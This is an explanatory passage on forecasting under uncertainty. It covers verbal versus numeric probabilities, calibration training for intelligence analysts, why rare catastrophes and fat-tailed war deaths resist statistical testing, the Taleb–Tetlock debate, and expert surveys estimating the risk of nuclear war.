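Numbers had a different effect when people had to produce them. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the same 208 officials, along with 1,561 members of the public, 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered with percentages and others chose from seven terms ranging from "remote" to "almost certainly".

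The officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words. Their answers were also more certain, averaging 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Among the public, people who used numbers had scores 11 percent worse.

The size of the gap depends on the range of probabilities assigned to each word. The researchers first assumed that each term covered an equal share of the scale, so that "remote" meant anything up to 14 percent. When they used narrower ranges for the extreme terms, the gap among officials fell to 6 or 8 percent. Friedman's later, larger survey found little overall difference between words and numbers.

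Weak performers accounted for most of the gap. Among people with better-than-average scores, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words. The researchers suggest that training or more effort might solve the problem, but this conclusion needs more support because they sorted people by their scores in the experiment itself. If using numbers made some normally good judges do badly, those people would fall into the low-scoring group, and leaving them out would shrink the gap. A better test would measure everyone's skill beforehand.

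Analysts who avoid numbers may lose information. In the 2018 study, Friedman and colleagues measured how much by rounding 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, each to the middle of a category. With three categories (low, medium and high), for example, every forecast above 67 percent became 83 percent. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average Brier score.

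| Forecasters | Seven terms in current US guidelines | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero. A forecast of 98 percent for an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83 percent raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times worse but still very good.

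Rounding forecasts to the seven official terms made almost no difference to most forecasters' accuracy. This suggests that the main problem with verbal probabilities is that readers misunderstand them, as Kennedy did. The rounding exercise couldn't measure that problem, because it assumed that everyone reads each term as the middle of its official range.

For people who weren't superforecasters, rounding their most extreme forecasts to seven equal categories slightly improved the typical score of those forecasts. This fits the earlier finding that the project's forecasters were overconfident when nearly certain. But the same rounding would be dangerous for rare disasters. The lowest term in the American guidelines covers 1 to 5 percent, so a reader can't tell whether a strike has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 20 chance of starting a wider war.

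### What training changes

The Good Judgment Project's course lasted about an hour and covered base rates, common biases and how to project trends from data. Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments, compared with forecasters who hadn't taken it. The project chose at random who took the course, so the result is good evidence that it worked.

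In a 2018 study, Friedman and colleagues found that trained forecasters could make finer distinctions between probabilities than untrained ones, even after allowing for accuracy, so the course seems to have done more than make people cautious. Education and skill with numbers made little difference, which is encouraging for intelligence agencies that employ people with varied backgrounds.

A 2024 study of working analysts, Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, was less encouraging. Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours, includes repeated quizzes with feedback, and teaches people to check their confidence by imagining a choice of bets. Someone who claims to be 80 percent sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if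 the answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 eight times in ten. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 80 percent sure.

About a week before the course, and typically a day after it, the analysts answered questions about city populations. They marked 20 statements true or false and said how sure they were of each answer; one statement was that New York had more people than Tokyo. For another 20 questions, they gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population.

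The analysts were overconfident about their ranges, which contained the right figure only about 56 percent of the time across the two tests. Training greatly reduced this overconfidence, by 1.17 standard deviations. On the true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were underconfident to begin with, and training made them more so, by 0.37 standard deviations.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence, whether or not it was too high. If the analysts had become better at judging how much they knew, they should have become more confident on the true-or-false questions. In addition, those who improved most on one kind of question did no better than the rest on the other kind, even though both were about city populations.

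The study had no untrained comparison group, so something other than the course could have changed the answers. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the change, since it should have helped with both kinds of question. Harder questions in the second test probably don't explain it either. The analysts' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell slightly after training, from 80 to 76 percent, but people are normally less underconfident on harder questions, and these analysts became more underconfident. Kelly and Mandel measured only average confidence and accuracy, so they can't show whether the analysts got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

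The course may explain the result. In one exercise, people assumed their answer was wrong and thought about why, which gave them no reason to become more confident. The feedback tables had labels for slight and extreme overconfidence, but only slight underconfidence.

Analysts also learn methods that nobody has properly tested. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) discusses a popular one, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list rival explanations and check how well each piece of evidence fits them. In one experiment, analysts who had learned and used the method gave less consistent probabilities than colleagues who hadn't learned it. For example, their estimates for the parts of a category were less likely to add up to their estimate for the whole. When others suggested testing the method in 2010, its developer, Richards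 Heuer, replied that he would probably ignore an experiment and "stick with my common sense judgment" if it didn't exactly copy real intelligence work.

### The risk of overcorrecting

Mandel and Tetlock complain more broadly that intelligence agencies warn analysts about overconfidence but almost never about underconfidence. They fear that analysts who hear this warning will lower their confidence in everything, which would make reports less certain than the evidence justifies and less useful to readers.

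They presented this as a hypothesis, and Kelly and Mandel later found roughly what it predicts. Kelly and Mandel also cite a 1987 experiment in which people who had been overconfident became underconfident after learning the right answers.

Whether lowering people's confidence does harm depends on how confident they were to begin with. The table shows how three groups would be affected if everyone became five points less sure, about the same drop as the two-minute briefing produced in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. The calculation uses a simplified version of the calibration penalty, which assumes that each person is equally sure of every answer.

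| Group | Average confidence | Share of answers right | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in Friedman's survey, without the briefing | 78% | about 57% | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| A perfectly calibrated group | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.003 |
| Canadian intelligence forecasts | 86% | 94% | 0.006 | 0.017 |

The officials gain nearly twice as much as the Canadian analysts lose. Mandel and Tetlock's warning is therefore a good reason not to give everyone the same training, but a weak reason to leave overconfident officials untrained. An intelligence unit that has scored its own forecasts can find out which way it errs and correct for that, but a cabinet that has never done so has to rely on studies of similar people, most of which point to overconfidence.

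The Brier score also treats errors in either direction as equally bad, but governments may not. If an analyst is 90 percent sure that an attack is coming but reports 70 percent, a government may fail to prepare. If an adviser is 90 percent sure that an invasion will succeed when the true chance is 70 percent, a government may start a war it should have avoided. Mandel and Tetlock argue that by treating overconfidence as the only problem, agencies avoid deciding which error they would rather risk.

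### From quizzes to decisions nobody can check

Players who attacked in a wargame and analysts who misjudged the population of Toronto faced little consequence. Real decisions bring fear, fatigue and political pressure, which could make people more careful or more prone to wishful thinking. Most of the training studies were also short. The Good Judgment Project was an exception, and the benefits of its course lasted, but its forecasters were volunteers who kept practising.

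A harder problem is that researchers need to know the right answers to show that training works. This makes overconfidence hardest to measure in the experiments that most resemble a decision to use force. In the 2018 study, researchers could check the forecasts once the questions closed, an average of 76 days later. The more realistic crises that Johnson and colleagues invented had no right answers, and they acknowledge that they could measure only confidence. Nobody can say whether the men who chose to storm the aircraft were too sure of success.

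Training is harder to trust on unanswerable questions, such as the long-term effects of a strike, because its benefits may not carry over from one task to another. Kelly and Mandel's analysts showed no carry-over even between two kinds of question about city populations, which have much more in common with each other than with the effects of a strike.

Even advice to be less certain can mislead people about rare disasters. Friedman's rule of thumb is that the chances of something that seems unlikely are closer to 40 percent than 10 percent. This suits his survey questions, but it would greatly overstate the chance of an event that happens once in a thousand cases.

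Suppose an adviser is 95 percent sure that a strike won't lead to nuclear war, but only 80 percent sure after taking a training course. The adviser's estimate of the risk has risen from 5 percent to 20 percent. If the true risk is 20 percent, the course has corrected a serious underestimate. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, the course has made the estimate worse, from 50 times too high to 200 times too high. If the strike goes ahead and no nuclear war follows, the adviser still won't know which estimate was closer to the true risk.

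## Why rare events leave so little to learn from

Suppose one adviser puts the risk that a strike will lead to nuclear war at 5 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Analysts could tell which estimate was closer to the truth only by observing the outcomes of many similar strikes. Rarer disasters require more observations, and no one would want nearly as many strikes as it would take to compare these two estimates.

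### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a 60 percent chance of happening. One always says 60 percent and the other always says 90. The calibrated forecaster will have the better Brier score in the long run, but luck could put the overconfident one ahead for a while.

When an event happens, the overconfident forecaster's penalty is 0.15 lower than the calibrated forecaster's (0.01 against 0.16). When it doesn't, the overconfident forecaster's penalty is 0.45 higher (0.81 against 0.36). The calibrated forecaster's average penalty is therefore lower by 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 per question.

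The lead varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. Over *n* questions, the standard error, which measures how much luck affects the average lead, is 0.29 divided by the square root of *n*. By convention, statisticians call a lead significant once it reaches 1.96 standard errors, because luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. A lead of 0.09 reaches that level after about 41 questions.

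If *p* is the true chance and *f* is the mistaken forecast, the general formula is:

*n* = 4 × 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*f* − *p*)²

| True chance | Mistaken forecast | Questions needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 41 | 25 |
| 10% | 30% | 35 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 3% | 380 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,840 | 3.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 38,400 | 3.8 |

In the last four rows, the mistaken forecast is three times too high, and detecting the error always takes about four events. For an event with a 1 percent chance, that means waiting through 380 questions. Forecasts of nuclear war can't be tested this way, because the test would require about four wars.

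Even these numbers are underestimates. With exactly 41 or 380 questions, the better forecaster's lead reaches the required level only about half the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes roughly twice as many questions. The questions also have to be independent, so that the answer to one gives no clue to the others. The proliferation judgements that Miller studied were not fully independent.

A different scoring rule can help a little, but no scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) mentions the logarithmic score, which very heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. If the true chance is 3 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent, the same calculation gives about 1,120 questions with the Brier score and 810 with the logarithmic score. But if the true chance is 1 percent and the forecaster says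 3 percent, the logarithmic score needs more questions, about 560 compared with 380 for the Brier score.

Finding the best forecaster in a crowd is harder still. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments in which 300 people, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, answered 100 questions. The most accurate people never won, and the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate.

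In Aldous's simulation, the best forecasters gave nearly the same answers, so they got nearly the same score. Many of the others were slightly less accurate, but a few got better scores because their errors happened to be in the direction events went. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, the best forecasters won more often.

Aldous assumed that people's errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes. The superforecasters also kept their lead in a second year, which luck wouldn't explain. Even so, his result is a reason not to trust an adviser just for winning one tournament. None of the events in his questions had a true chance below 5 percent, so a test on rare disasters would be even less reliable.

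### What a clean record shows

Nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since August 1945. If the annual chance of an attack is a constant *p*, the chance of 81 years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.6 percent, so the record is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any annual chance up to that figure. At 3.6 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 20 years would be 52 percent.

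The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, the upper limit on its chance is about 3 divided by *n*. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases, and the table gives exact figures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had ever died in their operations.

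| Cases without the event | Highest chance per case compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 81 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If each strike on a rival carried a one in four chance of serious reprisal, a government would still get through ten strikes without one about 6 percent of the time. A government with that record may therefore be wrong to think it knows how the rival will respond.

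The record is also compatible with an annual chance of 0.1 percent, or even zero, so the upper limit is not an estimate, though it is easy to mistake for one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that decision-makers should use neither the upper limit nor zero. They recommend starting with a prior, which is what people believed before they saw the record, and using the record to update it.

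One example is a new dye that doctors inject before taking X-rays. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients reacted to the new one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new dye's risk, twelve times the risk of the old dye. If doctors start by assuming the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, they estimate its risk at only 0.02 percent after the 167 patients.

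Nuclear war has no comparable event with a known rate on which to base an estimate. Someone who wants to be neutral might start with a prior that treats every annual chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 81 years without a nuclear attack, that prior gives an estimate of 1.2 percent a year and a 20 percent chance of an attack within 20 years. Another standard "neutral" prior, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and 100 percent, halves both estimates, to 0.6 percent a year and 10 percent over 20 years. Winkler and colleagues point out that both priors are unrealistic, since they give even odds that the annual chance is above 50 percent.

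Erring on the side of caution doesn't solve this, because it isn't always clear which estimate is the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the false alarm rate at about 1 in 4,300. Using that limit, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent using the best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000. The seemingly cautious figure made the illness look less likely than it was. Similarly, officials who assume that a missile warning system often gives false alarms will be slower to believe a warning of a real attack.

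The 3.6 percent limit also depends on the risk being constant, which it surely hasn't been. Suppose the chance was 1 percent a year for the first 61 years and 10 percent a year for the last 20. The world would have had about a 7 percent chance of getting through all 81 years, so the record can't rule this out at the 95 percent level. The record limits the total risk over those 81 years, but it is much weaker evidence of the risk now.

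The risk in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. After a close call, leaders may be more careful for a while, or they may conclude that they can take more risks. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress requested, lists seven ways a nuclear war could start, including escalation from a smaller conflict, an accident and an unauthorized launch. Each would have its own probability, and some depend on one another. The study concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the chance of nuclear war, and that analysts can often do more good by comparing the risks of different options than by estimating the overall risk.

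### Survivors and lucky escapes

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone looking back in 2026 will see 81 years without one, whether the annual chance was 0.1 percent or 5 percent. Some people conclude that the absence of past disasters is no evidence of safety.

One objection is that most nuclear attacks, whether a single bomb or a war between two countries, would leave survivors to write about them. The absence of such attacks is therefore evidence about how often they happen. If one nuclear attack in four would kill everyone, allowing for the missing witnesses raises the upper limit only from 3.6 to 4.8 percent a year. The correction is large only if nearly all attacks would kill everyone. If nine in ten would, the limit rises to 27 percent.

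Critics also object that survival can be evidence even when nobody could have observed the alternative. A prisoner who survives fifty shots from a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though the prisoner could never have observed being dead. Similarly, suppose that someone in 1945 thought the annual chance of a war that would kill everyone was equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent. The chance of 81 years without such a war is 92 percent at the lower figure and under 2 percent at the higher one. If that person is still alive in 2026, they should be about 98 percent sure that the lower figure was right.

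The prisoner, however, was alive before the shots and could have worked out the odds of survival in advance. Someone born in 1990 could not have done the same before being born, and philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as something they have learned or take it for granted. On the first view, the clean record is ordinary evidence that war was unlikely, but on the second it is no evidence against wars that would have left no one alive to consider the question.

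This dispute matters much less in practice for a limited nuclear attack than for human extinction. Historians can also study the dozens of known incidents that might have led to nuclear war. But to turn an incident into a probability, they have to judge how close it came to war, and that judgement is subject to the same problems that using the historical record was supposed to avoid.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

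Analysts who have no events to count can try to calculate a risk from theory. They might argue that a strike can lead to nuclear war only if several unlikely things all happen, then multiply the probabilities. The result can be very small, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why readers shouldn't take it at face value.

The calculated number is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants to know the chance of a catastrophe, full stop. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

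P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an event at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is one in 100. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Likewise, an adviser who says that a disaster is impossible can only mean that it is impossible if the adviser's beliefs are correct.

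Ord and colleagues collect evidence that flaws are common even in careful work. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is a minimum for the share of flawed papers, because a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

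Arguments about foreign governments are probably much less reliable than arguments in science. When officials in Friedman's survey were completely certain of an answer, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. If an argument about how a rival will respond has even a one in ten chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 100 when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is at least one in 1,000, however small the calculated risk.

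Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In an argument about a strike, the theory might be that governments won't risk their own survival. The model would apply this to one government, including how it would interpret the attack. Correct calculations will still give the wrong answer if that government mistakes a limited strike for the start of an invasion.

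They answer two objections. The first is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. That is possible for ordinary risks, but when the calculated risk is one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. The second is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt can never go away, but it can shrink if a second argument independently reaches the same conclusion.

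A more serious weakness is that someone has to guess how high the risk would be if the argument were flawed, and the answer depends heavily on that guess. The table varies the guess and keeps the other numbers from the example the same.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million |

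The formula is useful for showing that a tiny estimate isn't believable, but it is little help in producing a better one. It also matters only for very small risks. If an analyst puts the chance of failure at 10 percent, a small chance that the analysis is flawed barely changes that estimate.

### Judging forecasters after a disaster

After a surprise attack or a financial crash, people look for the experts who saw it coming. Judging forecasters this way rewards those who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced them to six years in prison. Higher courts later cleared the scientists.

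Lerch and colleagues tested the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, most near zero and a few very large. They compared three forecasters. The first made the best possible use of the available information, the second always predicted the long-run average, and the third added 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction. The table shows the average squared error of each, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5 percent of outcomes |
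|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who exaggerated everything did best on the extreme cases but was by far the worst overall. An inquiry that looked only at disasters would have rated that forecaster the best.

Reviewers can avoid this by sorting cases by what people predicted instead of by what happened. An inquiry into a surprise attack should ask how often the analyst who warned of it had also warned of attacks that never came. Governments seldom have the records to do this. An analyst who knows that people will remember only missed disasters also has good reason to warn too often.

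If a scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy, it can't show whether someone has judged the most extreme outcomes correctly. This is true even of rules that statisticians have designed to give extreme outcomes more weight. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. If a correct forecast of an event's size is mixed with a small enough share of another forecast that allows for far larger events, the expected score hardly changes, but the forecast of the most extreme outcomes becomes completely different.

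Suppose a conflict has a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing into a war that kills 100 million people. A forecaster who says this is impossible leaves out 10,000 expected deaths (100 million divided by 10,000). The mistake worsens the expected Brier score by 0.00000001 on the yes-or-no question of whether the war will happen.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem. They propose checking instead whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as forecasters said they would, and whether those that do are as severe as forecasters said. They applied this to forecasts of rainfall in Europe, where weather stations produce new observations every day. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that forecasters can be scored on less extreme questions, such as what level of damage only one event in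 a hundred will exceed. With wars, both approaches are still limited by the small number of cases.

### Wars have no typical size

Human heights cluster around an average, so measuring a few hundred people gives a good idea of the rest. Most wars, by contrast, are small, and a few very large ones account for most of the deaths. Statisticians say that quantities like war deaths have fat tails, and they measure how fat with a number called the tail index. If the index is 1, wars ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If it is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare.

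If every war killed at least 1,000 people, none could kill more than 8 billion, and deaths per war had a tail index of 0.5, half of all wars would kill fewer than 4,000 people, but the average would be about 5.7 million. About 98 percent of the expected deaths would come from the 1 percent of wars that killed more than 10 million.

Historians in that world with records of 100 wars would have a 37 percent chance of finding none of those giant wars in them. If they found none, they would probably calculate an average of around 100,000 deaths, which is more than fifty times too low. Nothing in their records would show that anything was missing.

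Real wars may be about as unpredictable. Taleb, Richman and colleagues put the tail index for wars well below 1 in *The Probability Conflation* (2023). When the index is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past cases never stabilises, however many there are. World population limits how many people a war can kill, but that limit is so far above the death tolls of most past wars that it does little to make their average more reliable. Pasquale Cirillo, who has studied war deaths with Taleb, calls such quantities "trivially not predictable" in his pages on fat tails in the survey *Forecasting* (2020).

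Even when the tail index is slightly above 1, there is little hope of estimating the average reliably. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate that at an index of about 1.13, an estimate of the average would need 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as one based on 30 observations of something like height.

This also makes it hard to tell whether the world has become more peaceful. There have been no wars between great powers on the scale of the world wars since 1945, and many scholars see this "long peace" as a lasting change. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the idea in 2018 with data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that a run of peace this long wouldn't be unusual even if the underlying risk had never changed. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant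 trend. The risk may have fallen, but there isn't enough data yet to tell.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb, a former options trader, has argued for years with Tetlock, of the Good Judgment Project, about whether forecasting tournaments can teach governments anything about catastrophes. They began by writing a paper together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013), in which they distinguished yes-or-no questions from situations where the harm can be of any size, and warned that yes-or-no forecasts capture such situations poorly.

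Taleb explains the difference with a story about a trader who thinks the market will probably go up but bets that it will go down. The bet makes sense because any rise will be small, while a fall may be large. To make money, a trader has to consider the size of each possible move as well as its probability.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows mathematically that a forecaster could get the probability of a large war exactly right and still have little idea of the danger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a conflict will kill more than 100,000 people. If every such war killed exactly 100,000, the expected number of deaths from such wars would be 1,000. With fat tails, that number is multiplied by α/(α − 1), where α is the tail index. An index of 1.5 gives 3,000 deaths, and an index of 1.15 gives about 7,700. At 1 or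 below, the expected number of deaths is not finite.

In experiments, people often seem to overestimate the chances of rare disasters, and psychologists call this a bias. Taleb thinks psychologists have missed that people may be considering how bad the disaster would be, which is reasonable outside a laboratory. People can overestimate a disaster's probability and still underestimate its expected harm.

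In a 2020 article mainly about the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb and colleagues dismissed the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks as the "superforecasting" masquerade. They wanted governments to study the whole range of possible harm, especially the extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest sea levels they can expect. Where a risk could spread through a whole society, they argued, governments should require evidence of no harm before going ahead.

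Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organizers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10 to 90 percent chance, because only those would separate good forecasters from bad ones within a reasonable time. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events get rarer, and said nobody knew at what point the methods stop helping because nobody had tested them on such events.

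But they argued that precaution also requires estimating probabilities. Anyone can imagine how a new crop or a particle collider might destroy the world. If governments refuse to ask how likely such disasters are, they must either ban everything or use hidden judgements of probability to choose which dangers to take seriously. Better forecasters would raise fewer false alarms. In a hypothetical comparison based loosely on tournament results, ordinary forecasters who caught half of all real threats would also raise the alarm in 31 percent of harmless cases, compared with 16 percent for superforecasters. The comparison used events with base rates of 10 to 90 percent, so it doesn't show that superforecasters would keep this advantage for rare events.

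In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues denied that the two approaches were complementary, and said that the 2013 paper had argued the opposite. They added that a forecast of "war" has no fixed meaning, since a war can kill 200 people or a million. Setting a precise threshold helps less than it seems to, because with fat tails, a small error in the probability corresponds to an enormous error in the size of event that has that probability. They also asked what difference it would make to a military planner to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent.

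The two sides also questioned each other's financial results, which have little bearing on wars. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the returns from his investments against market crashes, and Taleb and colleagues asked why people who were so good at forecasting weren't rich.

Taleb is right on the central mathematical point, that a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone can judge the harm from the worst outcomes. Tetlock has come close to agreeing. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of threats to human survival, because feedback is so slow.

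Better yes-or-no forecasts can be of practical use, although Taleb suggests otherwise. A shift from 15 to 17 percent may not change anyone's mind, but the errors in Friedman's survey were about 30 percentage points, and officials in his experiments supported proposals with good odds more than those with poor odds. Tetlock and colleagues hope that forecasts of small events, such as naval clashes, could also give early warning of large ones. That would be valuable, but it depends on knowing which clashes tend to lead to major wars, and there are few major wars to learn from.

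Taleb's alternative has a similar weakness. Statisticians can estimate the shape of the tail from past wars, with methods he calls powerful. But to apply that estimate to nuclear war, they have to assume that a nuclear war would follow the same pattern as wars fought with muskets and artillery. That assumption may be wrong, and Ord and colleagues' formula applies to it as much as to any other argument.

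Precaution is also hard to apply when every option is dangerous. Attacking a hostile state's nuclear programme risks starting a war, but holding back risks a worse one later, once that state has nuclear weapons. A rule of avoiding the worst outcome doesn't settle the choice. The leader still has to judge which war is more likely and how bad each would be, with almost no record of similar cases.

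## Expert estimates of the chance of nuclear war

In autumn 2022, American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated a 50 percent chance that President Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), fear of nuclear use apparently prompted an American campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. The Russian troops withdrew that November before they were surrounded, so the estimate was never tested.

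Leaders act on estimates of the chance of nuclear war that no outcome has tested. Scouras (2019) writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that these estimates rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Researchers have since asked larger groups of experts for numerical estimates and the reasons behind them, and have looked for ways to judge the answers without waiting to see whether a war occurs.

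### Five percent or one percent

The largest survey of this kind came from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, and the Open Nuclear Network (ONN), which tries to reduce nuclear risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the project's two surveys. Members of the American public took a shorter version.

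| Group | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates | Median as a yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.50% |

The yearly figures assume that the risk stays the same for 21 years. Alexander Sorg presented a later academic version, the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), at Harvard. Its medians for experts and superforecasters are the same as those in the earlier version.

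The period since 1945 is too short to show which group is right. The chance of getting through those 81 years without such a catastrophe is 82 percent at the experts' yearly rate and 96 percent at the superforecasters'. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be only 54 percent sure that the lower one is right. Reaching 95 percent would take about 1,500 years in total without a catastrophe.

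The experts also differed more among themselves than the two groups differed from each other. A quarter of the experts gave estimates of 18.5 percent or more, and another quarter gave 1 percent or less. Those with high estimates cited conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those with low estimates cited the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, the strength of deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

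Most of the experts on the panel worked in universities and think tanks, and very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, partly because the survey was only in English. The panel therefore had few people with direct experience of how Russian, Chinese or North Korean officials think. People who already worry about nuclear war may also be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the experts' median estimate.

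### What would change the estimates

Participants also estimated the chance of various events before 2030, and the risk of catastrophe if each event happened and if it didn't. The table shows the median answers for some of these events. A multiplier of 2 means the event would double the participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Multiplier, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Multiplier, superforecasters |
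|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Nuclear launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US that kills over 500 in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan that kills over 500 in a year | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

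These answers show which events the participants think the risk depends on. An expert with the median views on Taiwan puts the chance of an invasion at 25 percent, and an invasion would raise this expert's estimate of the risk of nuclear war from 5 percent to 11.5 percent. Since 5 percent is the weighted average of the estimates with and without an invasion, the estimate without one must be about 2.8 percent (0.25 × 11.5 + 0.75 × 2.8 ≈ 5). By 2030, this expert will therefore have either more than doubled the estimate or nearly halved it.

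The top row implies that most participants expect a limited nuclear attack to stay limited. Multiplying 5 percent by four gives 20 percent, which leaves an 80 percent chance that a deliberate attack wouldn't lead to 10 million deaths. No historical evidence supports this optimism, because nobody has ever had to stop a war after both sides had used nuclear weapons.

The multipliers don't measure causes, since a participant might lower their estimate after an arms control treaty only because the treaty would signal better relations. Williams and colleagues also had to discard at least one answer from 50 of the 151 participants because it contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. For example, a participant can't consistently say that the risk would fall both if an event happened and if it didn't.

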